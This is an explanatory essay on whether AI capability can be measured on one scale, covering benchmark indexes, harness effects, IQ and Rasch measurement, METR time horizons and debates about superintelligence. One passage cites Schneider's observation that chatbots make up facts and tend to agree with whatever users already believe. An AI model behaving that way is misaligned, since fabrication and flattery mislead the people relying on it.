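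The second component had high positive weights on benchmarks of long tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer or running a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as a description of Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

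The second component was only borderline significant, but a later comparison makes it less likely to be an accident. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their overall score would predict, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores.

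Claudiness, a difference in style between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, is a modest exception to a single scale. Anthropic's models have improved at both mathematics and software engineering, so a new Claude can still beat a much older OpenAI model at both. Claudiness matters when models from the two companies have similar overall scores, because it can then determine which one scores higher on each test.

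Other analyses have divided abilities more finely. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues reported three factors, though Kearns suspects that one of them, comprehension, mostly measured model size. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch fitted a version of its index that gives each test-taker four scores, which they named fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and legacy question-answering.

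The version with four scores predicted results that the researchers had held back much better than the version with one. However, only about 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a result. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the previous one in its family. The test-takers also included people, who often solve puzzles that models fail but miss science questions that models answer correctly. The extra dimensions may therefore be needed partly to capture differences between people and models, rather than differences among models.

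### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Two leading models from 2026 show how reversals arise between models that are close together. The scores below, all percentages, come from the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except for Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
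| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7 | 30.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| FrontierCode Main (coding) | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (hard academic questions) | 57.2 | 63.6 |

Neither model is better on every benchmark. Astra is far ahead on the puzzle games and mathematics, and Opus 5 is clearly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. The gaps on the two coding benchmarks are too small to mean much.

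Interpreting Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 requires some care because results depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between steps. OpenAI's table lists that score beside 30.2 per cent for Opus 5.

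Scores can depend more on the harness than on the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI changed how it retained and condensed the model's earlier work.

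The 62.7 per cent is therefore the fairer figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2, provided Opus 5 also used a standard harness. But changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than its lead of about 32 over Opus 5. A harness built for Opus 5 might narrow the gap considerably, so the ranking could apply to a model together with its harness rather than to the model alone.

Astra leads Opus 5 on 18 of the 20 benchmarks in OpenAI's table that have scores for both models, leaving aside safety tests and combined indexes. But OpenAI chose these benchmarks to launch its own product, so the lead doesn't establish that Astra is better overall. The same table includes a combined index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on which Opus 5 leads by 63.1 to 61.2.

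A new edition of a combined index can also change the order. In the edition in OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, led Astra by 4.5 points, and Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. These shifts are large compared with the gaps between leading models.

Astra's many wins are some evidence that it is stronger than Opus 5, but a reasonable mix of benchmarks puts Opus 5 ahead, so the comparison isn't clear. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is clearer, because it scored at least as high in all ten of Hendrycks's domains. Changing how much each test counts often leaves the order of successive generations the same, but it often changes the order of the best models released around the same time.

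### Who chooses the tests and the models

A general factor describes a particular set of models on a particular set of tests. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable and widely used. Developers know which benchmarks are widely used and can train their models to do well on them. If every developer works on the same popular skills, scores on those skills will rise together even if improving one does nothing for the others. Skills that nobody tests could stay the same or get worse without affecting the factor.

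We need unusual tests to find out whether the general factor extends beyond the usual ones. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general factor is not just a result of training for popular tests. But one of the three, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. That test correlated strongly with an earlier ARC-AGI puzzle test, although only six models had taken both.

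Ten models are too few to settle the question. Reading an image is also a separate obstacle from reasoning about it. In another test, which involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when the researchers also described the situation in words, though the description added no new information. How much this weakness affects a model's overall result therefore depends on how much of the battery uses pictures.

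The result depends just as much on which models are included. Nearly all the models in these studies are general-purpose language models. The chess program and the self-driving car that Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare are missing because they can't attempt most of the benchmarks. Epoch's index would exclude them because it requires four usable scores. A strong factor among language models therefore doesn't show that all AI systems fall on a single scale, any more than a strong factor among people shows that all animals do.

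Within the group of models it covers, a factor summarises which models tend to do better and helps predict how a model will do on a similar test it hasn't taken. But we can't tell from it why the scores go together. Epoch describes two possibilities, which resemble the dispute between Spearman and Thomson over human intelligence. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" case, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

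Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as potentially stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks. In the contingent case, language models would line up only as long as developers kept working on every ability at once. A company that put all its effort into one skill could produce a model far ahead on that skill and behind on everything else.

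## Can we say how much smarter one mind is than another?

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's domains, so it clearly ranks above GPT-4. But people who follow AI also want to know whether a new model was a big leap, whether progress is speeding up, and whether a machine could be a thousand times smarter than a person. These questions are about amounts, which even an undisputed ranking doesn't provide.

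### Stretching the scale

Suppose a psychologist scores a mouse at 1, a dull person at 9 and Albert Einstein at 10. A colleague then raises every score to the tenth power.

| | Mouse | Dull person | Einstein | Mouse to dull person | Dull person to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Tenth powers | 1 | 3.5 billion | 10 billion | 3.5 billion | 6.5 billion |

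Both scales put the three minds in the same order, but the first gap is larger on the original scores and the second is larger on the new ones. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the psychologists haven't made a mistake, but they also haven't found out which gap is really larger.

Some comparisons of gaps stay the same however the scale is stretched. The gap between the mouse and Einstein is always larger than the gap between the mouse and the dull person, because the dull person ranks between the mouse and Einstein. But when two gaps are next to each other, such as mouse to dull person and dull person to Einstein, we can't tell from the order alone which is larger.

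### Yudkowsky's line

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand towards the left, with the last two almost together, and the line continues right towards far greater minds. He thinks people instead picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

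To say how much smarter one mind is than another, we need a way to compare the gaps between minds. With length, we can check whether two gaps are equal by laying the same rod along each. For minds, Yudkowsky offers distance "in the space of brain designs". By this measure, Einstein and the village idiot are close together because they have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. Biologists could try to measure such distances in genetic changes or years of evolution. But a small change in design can make a large difference to performance, as a loose wire does in a radio. A list of brain parts also wouldn't separate mice from Einstein, because mice have all three parts Yudkowsky lists, the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

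In chess, people seem to be very far apart in performance. A player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than an opponent's should score about ten times as many game points. Roughly, a very weak player rates near 0, the median player 1,000 and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen 2,850. So Carlsen is almost twice as far above the median player as the median player is above the very weak one. The chess program Stockfish has had a rating of about 3,600, though on a separate list that may not match the human one. If the lists do match, human players span most of the range between the very weak player and Stockfish.

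We could also measure the gaps by the ratio of expected scores. The median player should outscore the very weak one by about 300 to 1, and Carlsen should outscore the median player by about 42,000 to 1. By this measure, Carlsen's lead over the median player is more than 130 times as large as the median player's lead over the very weak one, while in rating points it is less than twice as large. The players' results are the same either way. Ratings are better for placing players on a line, because two successive leads of 400 points add up to 800, while the ratios multiply. That is a good reason to use ratings for the line, but it doesn't show how much more chess ability Carlsen has.

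The spacing depends on the task as well. In theoretical physics, the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot would all score zero, and only Einstein would score higher. In learning a native language, both humans succeed and both animals fail, so the humans would score about the same. To place all four on a single scale of intelligence, we would have to decide how much each kind of task counts. Reasonable weightings may all put Einstein above the village idiot and the village idiot above the mouse, but which gap is larger may still depend on the weighting.

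Yudkowsky mainly wants to show that there is room for minds far beyond Einstein. That claim requires only that minds can be ranked, not that the distances between them can be measured. But some readers have treated his line as a forecast that AI will pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The line would support that forecast only if its spacing matched the time or effort developers need to get from one to the other, and brain anatomy is weak evidence about either.

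### What an IQ point is

IQ seems to have the units that Yudkowsky's line lacks. A traditional IQ test produces them in three steps:

1. Psychologists rank a large sample of people by their total scores on the test.
2. They give each rank the position it would have on a bell curve. Someone who beats 84 per cent of the sample is one standard deviation above average.
3. They call the average 100 and the standard deviation 15, so this person has an IQ of 115. Someone who beats 97.7 per cent has an IQ of 130.

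If everyone in the top half of the sample had doubled their score, nobody's IQ would change, because the ranks would stay the same.

"Twice as smart" has no meaning in IQ points. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300. An IQ of 0 is a point about 6.7 standard deviations below average, not a complete lack of intelligence.

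A gap of 40 IQ points is ten times a gap of 4, and that ratio stays the same whatever average and standard deviation we choose. But the ratio depends on the bell curve that psychologists imposed on the scores. Gregory Lewis (2026) concludes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that equal IQ gaps are equal amounts of intelligence only because we stipulate it.

One defence of the bell curve is that many small, independent influences on intelligence should produce a bell curve when added together. But the influences might multiply instead. Suppose every 15 IQ points mean 20 per cent more real ability, and set ability at 100 for an IQ of 100. Going from 85 to 100 then adds about 17 units of ability, and going from 130 to 145 adds about 29. Each person's IQ would be the same either way, so we can't tell from IQ scores whether the influences add or multiply.

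Psychologists still average IQ scores and get sensible results. As Lewis explains, these statistical methods work even when the scale is moderately warped, and researchers often want to know only which group scores higher.

### Does intelligence come in amounts at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell objects, more basically, that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities, and build this into their models, without testing the assumption. We could rank minds on an attribute even if it didn't come in amounts.

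We can't lay two people's reasoning end to end, as we can with rods. But in 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which provides a test for attributes that can't be combined this way. It applies when two things together affect a third, as a person's ability and a problem's difficulty affect the chance of solving the problem. The test uses only the order of those chances.

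We can compare gaps in ability without first choosing a unit by measuring them against gaps in difficulty. Suppose a middling group does exactly as well on hard problems as a weak group does on medium ones, and a strong group does exactly as well on hard problems as the middling group does on medium ones. Each step up in ability makes up for the same step in difficulty, from medium to hard, so the two steps in ability are equal.

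This works only if such trade-offs are consistent, and they may not be. Here are some invented success rates, in per cent:

| | Hard problems | Medium problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Middling group | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Strong group | 45 | 70 | 80 |

The ranking is perfect, since stronger groups always do better and easier problems always have higher success rates. The middling group solves 25 per cent of the hard problems and the weak group solves 20 per cent of the medium ones, so the step from weak to middling more than makes up for the step from medium to hard. The strong group solves 70 per cent of the medium problems and the middling group solves 65 per cent of the easy ones, so the step from middling to strong more than makes up for the step from easy to medium. Together, the steps from weak to strong should therefore more than make up for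 the steps from easy to hard. But the strong group solves only 45 per cent of the hard problems, while the weak group solves 60 per cent of the easy ones.

No numbers for ability and easiness could produce this order by addition, because the table fails a condition called double cancellation. If finely graded groups and problems met this condition and some related ones, ability would have an interval scale.

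Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, are the best-known reply to Michell. They use the formula:

**log of the odds of success = ability − difficulty**

When the formula uses natural logarithms, one more point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. If the formula is true, success rates always satisfy double cancellation. Researchers can check whether people's answers fit the formula, so they no longer have to assume that ability is a quantity.

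This only partly answers Michell. Lewis points out that if researchers select questions because they fit the model, the good fit can't confirm the model. Without such selection, most sets of questions don't fit, because some questions separate strong people from weak ones more sharply than others do. Researchers then add a slope for each question to account for this, as Epoch does for each benchmark, but a point of ability no longer has the same effect on every question.

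Michell also noticed that perfectly precise questions, which everyone above a certain ability passes and everyone below it fails, would show who is ahead of whom but not by how much. A test would therefore lose its interval scale if its questions became perfectly precise. Lewis suggests that less precise questions may be more informative, as long as the variation in people's answers comes from their ability and not from distractions or other noise.

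Even if a test fitted a Rasch model perfectly, equal steps on its scale might not be equal steps in intelligence, because the scale would measure how well people answer the test's questions.

### Why AI progress has no good vertical axis

The same problem affects graphs of AI progress, which usually plot some score against time. Lewis argues that no available score is an interval scale of AI capability. To infer an amount of capability from a score, we need the score to track what the test measures, and what the test measures to track what we care about. Both relationships can be loose if we only want a ranking. If you get six out of ten on a maths test and your friend gets four, you are probably better at maths. To conclude that you are 50 per cent better, we would need both relationships to be almost exact.

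Benchmark scores fail this requirement because a few points can mean a lot or a little. An autopilot that lands safely 99 per cent of the time is useless, so the last fraction of a per cent matters most. But a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems in its main set. If a model suddenly solves 60 more, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

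Elo ratings do better because they correspond to something definite, the odds of winning. They can be converted to a ratio scale, on which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. But they measure only winning, and the size of a lead depends partly on the contest. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob and that they compete for jobs. If employers can detect differences of 1 per cent, Alice wins nearly every time and has a far higher rating. If employers notice only differences of 50 per cent, the two have similar ratings, even though Alice is still 10 per cent more productive.

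The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and its intervals depend on an assumed S-shaped curve relating capability to benchmark score. On that curve, going from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 50 to 73. A straight line cut off at both ends fits the scores about equally well and would give somewhat different gaps. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the broad trend would stay the same. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models. A ten-point gap therefore need not represent the same difference in capability at every point on the index.

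Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, calculated that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 may have been twice GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Many people had felt that the earlier gain was larger. The researchers suggested that sparse data on old models, or the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the disagreement. Lewis thinks the calculated gaps simply reflect the assumptions behind the index.

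Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024, which shows up both on the index and in the lengths of tasks models can complete. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many test mathematics, coding and reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models were good at. Steady progress could therefore have looked faster because the tests had changed. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks might really separate models more sharply, and the index might correctly account for that.

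One reader replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the post. Another argued that even temperature is less simple than it looks, since someone could treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. This is a fair warning not to expect any scale to be free of convention. But physicists have a well-tested theory that gives them reasons to use kelvin, and no theory of intelligence gives similar reasons to use the Epoch index.

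Jeff Caruso, who is launching a quarterly assessment of AI, replied that his panel will estimate a probability instead of an amount of capability. The panel will use the number to express how confident it is about how close AI is to a defined threshold. This avoids inventing units of capability, but Caruso accepts that defining the threshold is still an unsolved problem.

### Substitutes with real units

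Computing power, on which Kurzweil based his argument, has a real unit, the arithmetic operation. Among models with similar designs and training methods, those trained with more operations are generally smarter, so the count is useful for ranking them. But it measures what developers put into a model, not how smart the model is. Suppose a new method lets them match an old model with a tenth of the computing. Using the full amount with the new method would make a better model, but not necessarily one ten times as capable. *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* makes the related point that it is hard to say how much computing corresponds to AGI.

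Measures of a single ability can have real units too, such as the number of digits a person can remember. Among people, digit memory correlates somewhat with intelligence. In a discussion of *The length of horizons*, a commenter imagines aliens with far larger working memories than ours. Differences in memory might barely affect how well these aliens think, because something else would limit it. The commenter thinks the same is true of AI models, so a measure that tracks intelligence well in people may track it poorly in them.

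METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it with a formula much like Epoch's:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))**

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and α sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent.

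Minutes have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but it doesn't follow that one model is twice as intelligent. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, from zero to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings instead, the update is about 1.3 doublings, while going from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 is about 8.2.

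His explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. If each extra point of difficulty doubles the time a task takes, a machine that gains one point of ability a year will double its horizon every year, even though its ability rises in a straight line. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points more tasks completed. The exponential curve for horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch index may therefore show the same progress on different scales.

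The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as other testers on tasks from its own code. Timing faster people would shorten every horizon, though it might not change how quickly horizons double.

METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity doesn't translate directly to other work. The figures for recent models are also very uncertain, because these models are near the top of the range that the tasks cover. A model's horizon can even fall when the model does better. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25 per cent, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter points out that the horizon would have to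 become infinite once machines can do tasks that no person can, which may have more to do with how the horizon is defined than with how capable the machines are.

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad substitute, because what people pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. But the price doesn't show how much smarter the model is. Even in good units, a trend may not be safe to extend. One reader pointed out that if revenue at the AI company Anthropic kept growing on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

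### What claims about an explosion require

Claims about an intelligence explosion differ in what they need from the scale.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A machine could be smarter than every human | Order |
| Each machine will design a smarter one | Order |
| AI will go from a dull person's level to Einstein's within a year | Order and a calendar |
| The latest advance was larger than the one before | A way to rank gaps |
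| Each advance is twice as large as the last | An interval scale |
| Machine intelligence doubles every year | A ratio scale |

We can sometimes rank gaps without units. Lewis observes that the United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is much larger. Most people would accept this without a unit of democracy. We may be able to make similar judgements about minds when one gap is tiny and the other enormous, but these judgements quickly become disputed, as Yudkowsky and Hofstadter's disagreement about Einstein shows.

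Machines could keep improving forever without surpassing humans. If successive machines scored 5, 7, 8, 8.5 and so on, each gaining half as much as the one before, they would never pass 9. If the least intelligent human scored 9, each machine would be smarter than the last but still below every human. No stretching of the scale would change this, because stretching keeps the scores in the same order.

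Nick Bostrom's equations for the speed of an intelligence explosion, which Ernest Davis has criticised, require more than a ranking of minds, because they treat intelligence as something with a rate of change. But we don't need these equations to describe machines suddenly taking over research. If AI went from helping with a few experiments to running a whole laboratory in six months, the change would be fast whatever scale we used for intelligence, because we would be measuring how long it took.

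## Can a machine be smarter than humans if its abilities are uneven?

AI systems have long been far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and even a machine that could run a laboratory might fail at things most people find easy. Critics say this unevenness makes it a mistake to ask whether an AI system is smarter than a human. Their opponents reply that human abilities are uneven too, and that this is no reason to doubt that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

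### Kelly's two steps

Kelly made the critics' case in 2017, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argued that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do it, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another and "cannot optimize every dimension".

Felten's example of center fielders who beat him on every dimension refutes the first step. Kelly also contradicts that step when he ends by granting that he could be wrong and calls superhuman AI a remote but possible threat. If the claim that AI could become smarter than humans were meaningless, it couldn't have even a small chance of being true.

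The second step is a prediction about what engineers can build, so evidence can count for or against it. Kelly compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He also observes that after two hundred years of industry, different physical machines beat us at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

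Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with given resources, but a machine may have more resources than a brain. Suppose each point of memory, reasoning or spatial skill takes the same amount of resources, and a human brain has enough for 18 points, 6 for each ability. A machine with enough for 30 points can have 10 for each. Every point it puts into memory is a point it can't put into reasoning, as Kelly says, but it still outscores the human on all three. A specialised machine with all 30 points in memory would beat it at memory, but that wouldn't change how the first machine compares with the human.

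The prediction is more plausible if the machine has to beat the best human at each skill. A person who gave up everything else for memory could have 18 points in memory and none in reasoning or spatial skill, and other people could specialize in those the same way. To beat all three specialists at their own skills, the machine would need more than 18 points in each, or more than 54 in total. So a machine could beat a typical person at everything long before it beat every expert.

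Language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which suggests that trade-offs between their abilities have been mild so far. Specialized tools are also easier to combine in software than in hardware. A language model that is bad at long division can run a calculator program, but nobody can combine a crane, a racing car and a scalpel into one useful device. Kelly can hardly object that the model and the calculator are several minds rather than one, since he describes the human mind as a society of many kinds of thinking. His prediction may still come true, but the general principle of trade-offs isn't enough to support it without evidence about particular machines.

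### What Bostrom's definition asks for

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds us "in virtually all domains of interest". It doesn't have to dominate us, because "virtually" allows it to be worse than us in a few domains. "Greatly" is a stricter requirement than dominance, because one profile can dominate another while being only slightly better. "Of interest" excludes domains nobody cares about, but it is unclear from the definition who decides which domains those are.

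How much an exception matters depends on its size and on how much weight that domain gets. Suppose a machine leads a person by 5 points in 19 domains and trails by 5 in a twentieth. The person comes out ahead overall only if the twentieth domain gets more than half of the total weight. If the machine trails by 95 points in that domain instead, equal weights produce a tie. So a machine that met Bostrom's definition would clearly be smarter than humans, as long as its few failures weren't enormous or central to what we mean by intelligence.

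The philosopher Susan Schneider uses a stricter definition, in which a superintelligent AI outsmarts humans in every way possible, so a single lasting human advantage would disqualify it. A machine can be smarter than a person without meeting either definition, in the way that a person is smarter than a bat.

### Does a fast rise need a single scale?

Bostrom also expects machines to pass quickly from human level to far above it. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) objects that this forecast relies on treating intelligence as one number. Davis grants that Bostrom would call the number a simplification, but he thinks the case for a quick rise is significantly weaker without it.

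Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six for building and running experiments and four for deciding what to try and what the results mean. A machine that does the first part instantly but is no better than a person at the second finishes in four weeks. That is 2.5 times as fast, and further improvement at running experiments can't make it any faster. If intelligence were one quantity, a smarter machine would speed up both parts, and this limit wouldn't exist.

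Davis accepts that some things connected with intelligence, such as processing speed and memory size, have definite amounts. But nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and he says a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could do the same work if we waited.

Davis also doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom stresses that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular control over the world. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. A supercomputer might compare to us as a human does to a mouse, or as an elephant does to a mouse.

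Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He points out that Bostrom offered his equations as illustrations, and that a note in Bostrom's book says one could "instead represent a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". A whole profile of abilities could then replace the single number.

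Bensinger prefers a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which doesn't mention intelligence at all:

1. People can create systems with greater programming ability than their own.
2. Those systems can create systems with greater programming ability still, and so on.
3. Increases in programming ability go together with increases in various reasoning abilities.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, those reasoning abilities will explode.

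This avoids the objection that intelligence has no single scale, but it raises two empirical questions, which Bensinger lists. The first is whether each improvement in programming will speed up the next or whether progress will keep stalling. The second is whether abilities such as strategy and scientific research will rise along with programming or lag far behind. The second question leaves Davis's worry unresolved. Bensinger also suggests that programming itself could divide into two abilities, searching for suitable code and testing it.

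Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect anything as informative as the human general factor to appear in advanced AI. Researchers have since found a strong common factor among language models, which supports Chalmers's third premise more than Bensinger had grounds to expect. The support is still limited, because developers have been working on many abilities at once, and a machine that rewrote its own code might not do the same.

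Bensinger thinks Davis's point about speed identifies the danger rather than dismissing it. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But Bensinger accepts that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it might take longer than the thinking. Kelly makes this point more strongly, arguing that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is.

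Bensinger also defends the use of vague quantities. He imagines a Sumerian merchant who predicts, soon after the invention of writing, that writing will make society's "knowledge level" grow faster and faster. Knowledge isn't one quantity, but the merchant has still learned something about the future. This is a fair defence of predicting a direction. It helps less with timing, which Davis was disputing, because a merchant who expected the acceleration within his grandchildren's lifetimes would have been wrong by thousands of years.

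### The chimpanzee comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer Davis in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity, and that greater intelligence may not always lead to greater power. But they say that animal intelligence isn't a simple quantity either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". They think a similar gap could open between AI and us.

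The comparison shows that a mind can have many separate abilities and still be far ahead of another, but not whether AI will get that far ahead. It also mixes individual ability with culture. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that human intelligence put us on the moon, but no individual could have done that without other people's knowledge. AI systems can also share knowledge, by copying it.

In July 2025, the writer Daniel Reeves proposed in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* that artificial general intelligence be defined as the point when we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than people. He thinks AI will reach that point eventually, though we may not be able to say exactly when, just as nobody can name the day on which a growing baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

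Reeves acknowledged that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but decided that his argument didn't require them to be. Chimpanzees may beat us at a few specific things, but they survive because humans let them. This undercuts his definition of general intelligence. If people can control the fate of chimpanzees without beating them at everything, a machine could control the fate of people before it met that definition.

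The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped Reeves with the argument, disagreed on one point. He expects that even very skilled AI systems will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for the systems themselves. They will learn to avoid many of their weak spots, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something really big will still run into tasks it is very bad at. Easwaran thinks a catastrophe remains possible, but that the danger will look weirder than it does in stories where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

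### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant system" for an AI that far exceeds people at some things and has serious deficits at others, but isn't narrow like a chess program. She puts chatbots in this category. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes.

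Schneider doubts that anyone will build a "strict AGI", a machine that behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks, on the way to something greater. Chatbots already exceed humans in some respects, so developers would have to make them worse at those things to produce a human profile, and they have no reason to. If chatbots lost their remaining deficits, they would go from savant to superintelligence without resembling humans in between. Many people expect AI to match humans before surpassing them, and Schneider warns that those who wait for a humanlike machine may miss what is already happening. She also allows that AI may never surpass humans in every respect, perhaps falling short in reasoning about emotions or morality.

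Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt Schneider's criticism, though they mention that many autistic people find the idea of savants problematic. They call intelligence familiar if it works like ours and strange if it doesn't, without ranking one above the other. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but both animals, like us, have to find food and mates. AI has no such history, and its makers give it its goals, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence we have met.

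They make several predictions:

- AI systems will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same subject.
- AI with a broad range of abilities will not pass through a stage of being humanlike overall.
- Even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious.
- People will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds and AI systems have different designs.

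The last prediction resembles Kelly's, but it rests on differences in design rather than limited budgets, so a bigger budget wouldn't refute it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a savant-like system is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They disagree with Bostrom about how many human advantages will remain and how important those will be, though the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since his definition also allows some exceptions.

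### One foolish error, one brilliant score

Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs don't understand what they see, and the psychologist Gary Marcus has used them to call this kind of AI superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make perceptual mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

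If a mind is a profile of different abilities, one failure or success is evidence about only one part of it. Failing a task that a toddler passes would put a machine below the toddler if all minds instead lay on one line and tasks ran from easy to hard in the same order for everyone. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special tricks for IQ tests.

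If two abilities have a correlation of r among people, the best guess about a person's standing on one, in standard deviations from average, is r times their standing on the other. With a correlation of 0.56, someone two standard deviations above average in vocabulary should be about 1.1 above average in arithmetic. An IQ score is informative about a person because abilities are correlated among people, but those correlations are no evidence about a machine.

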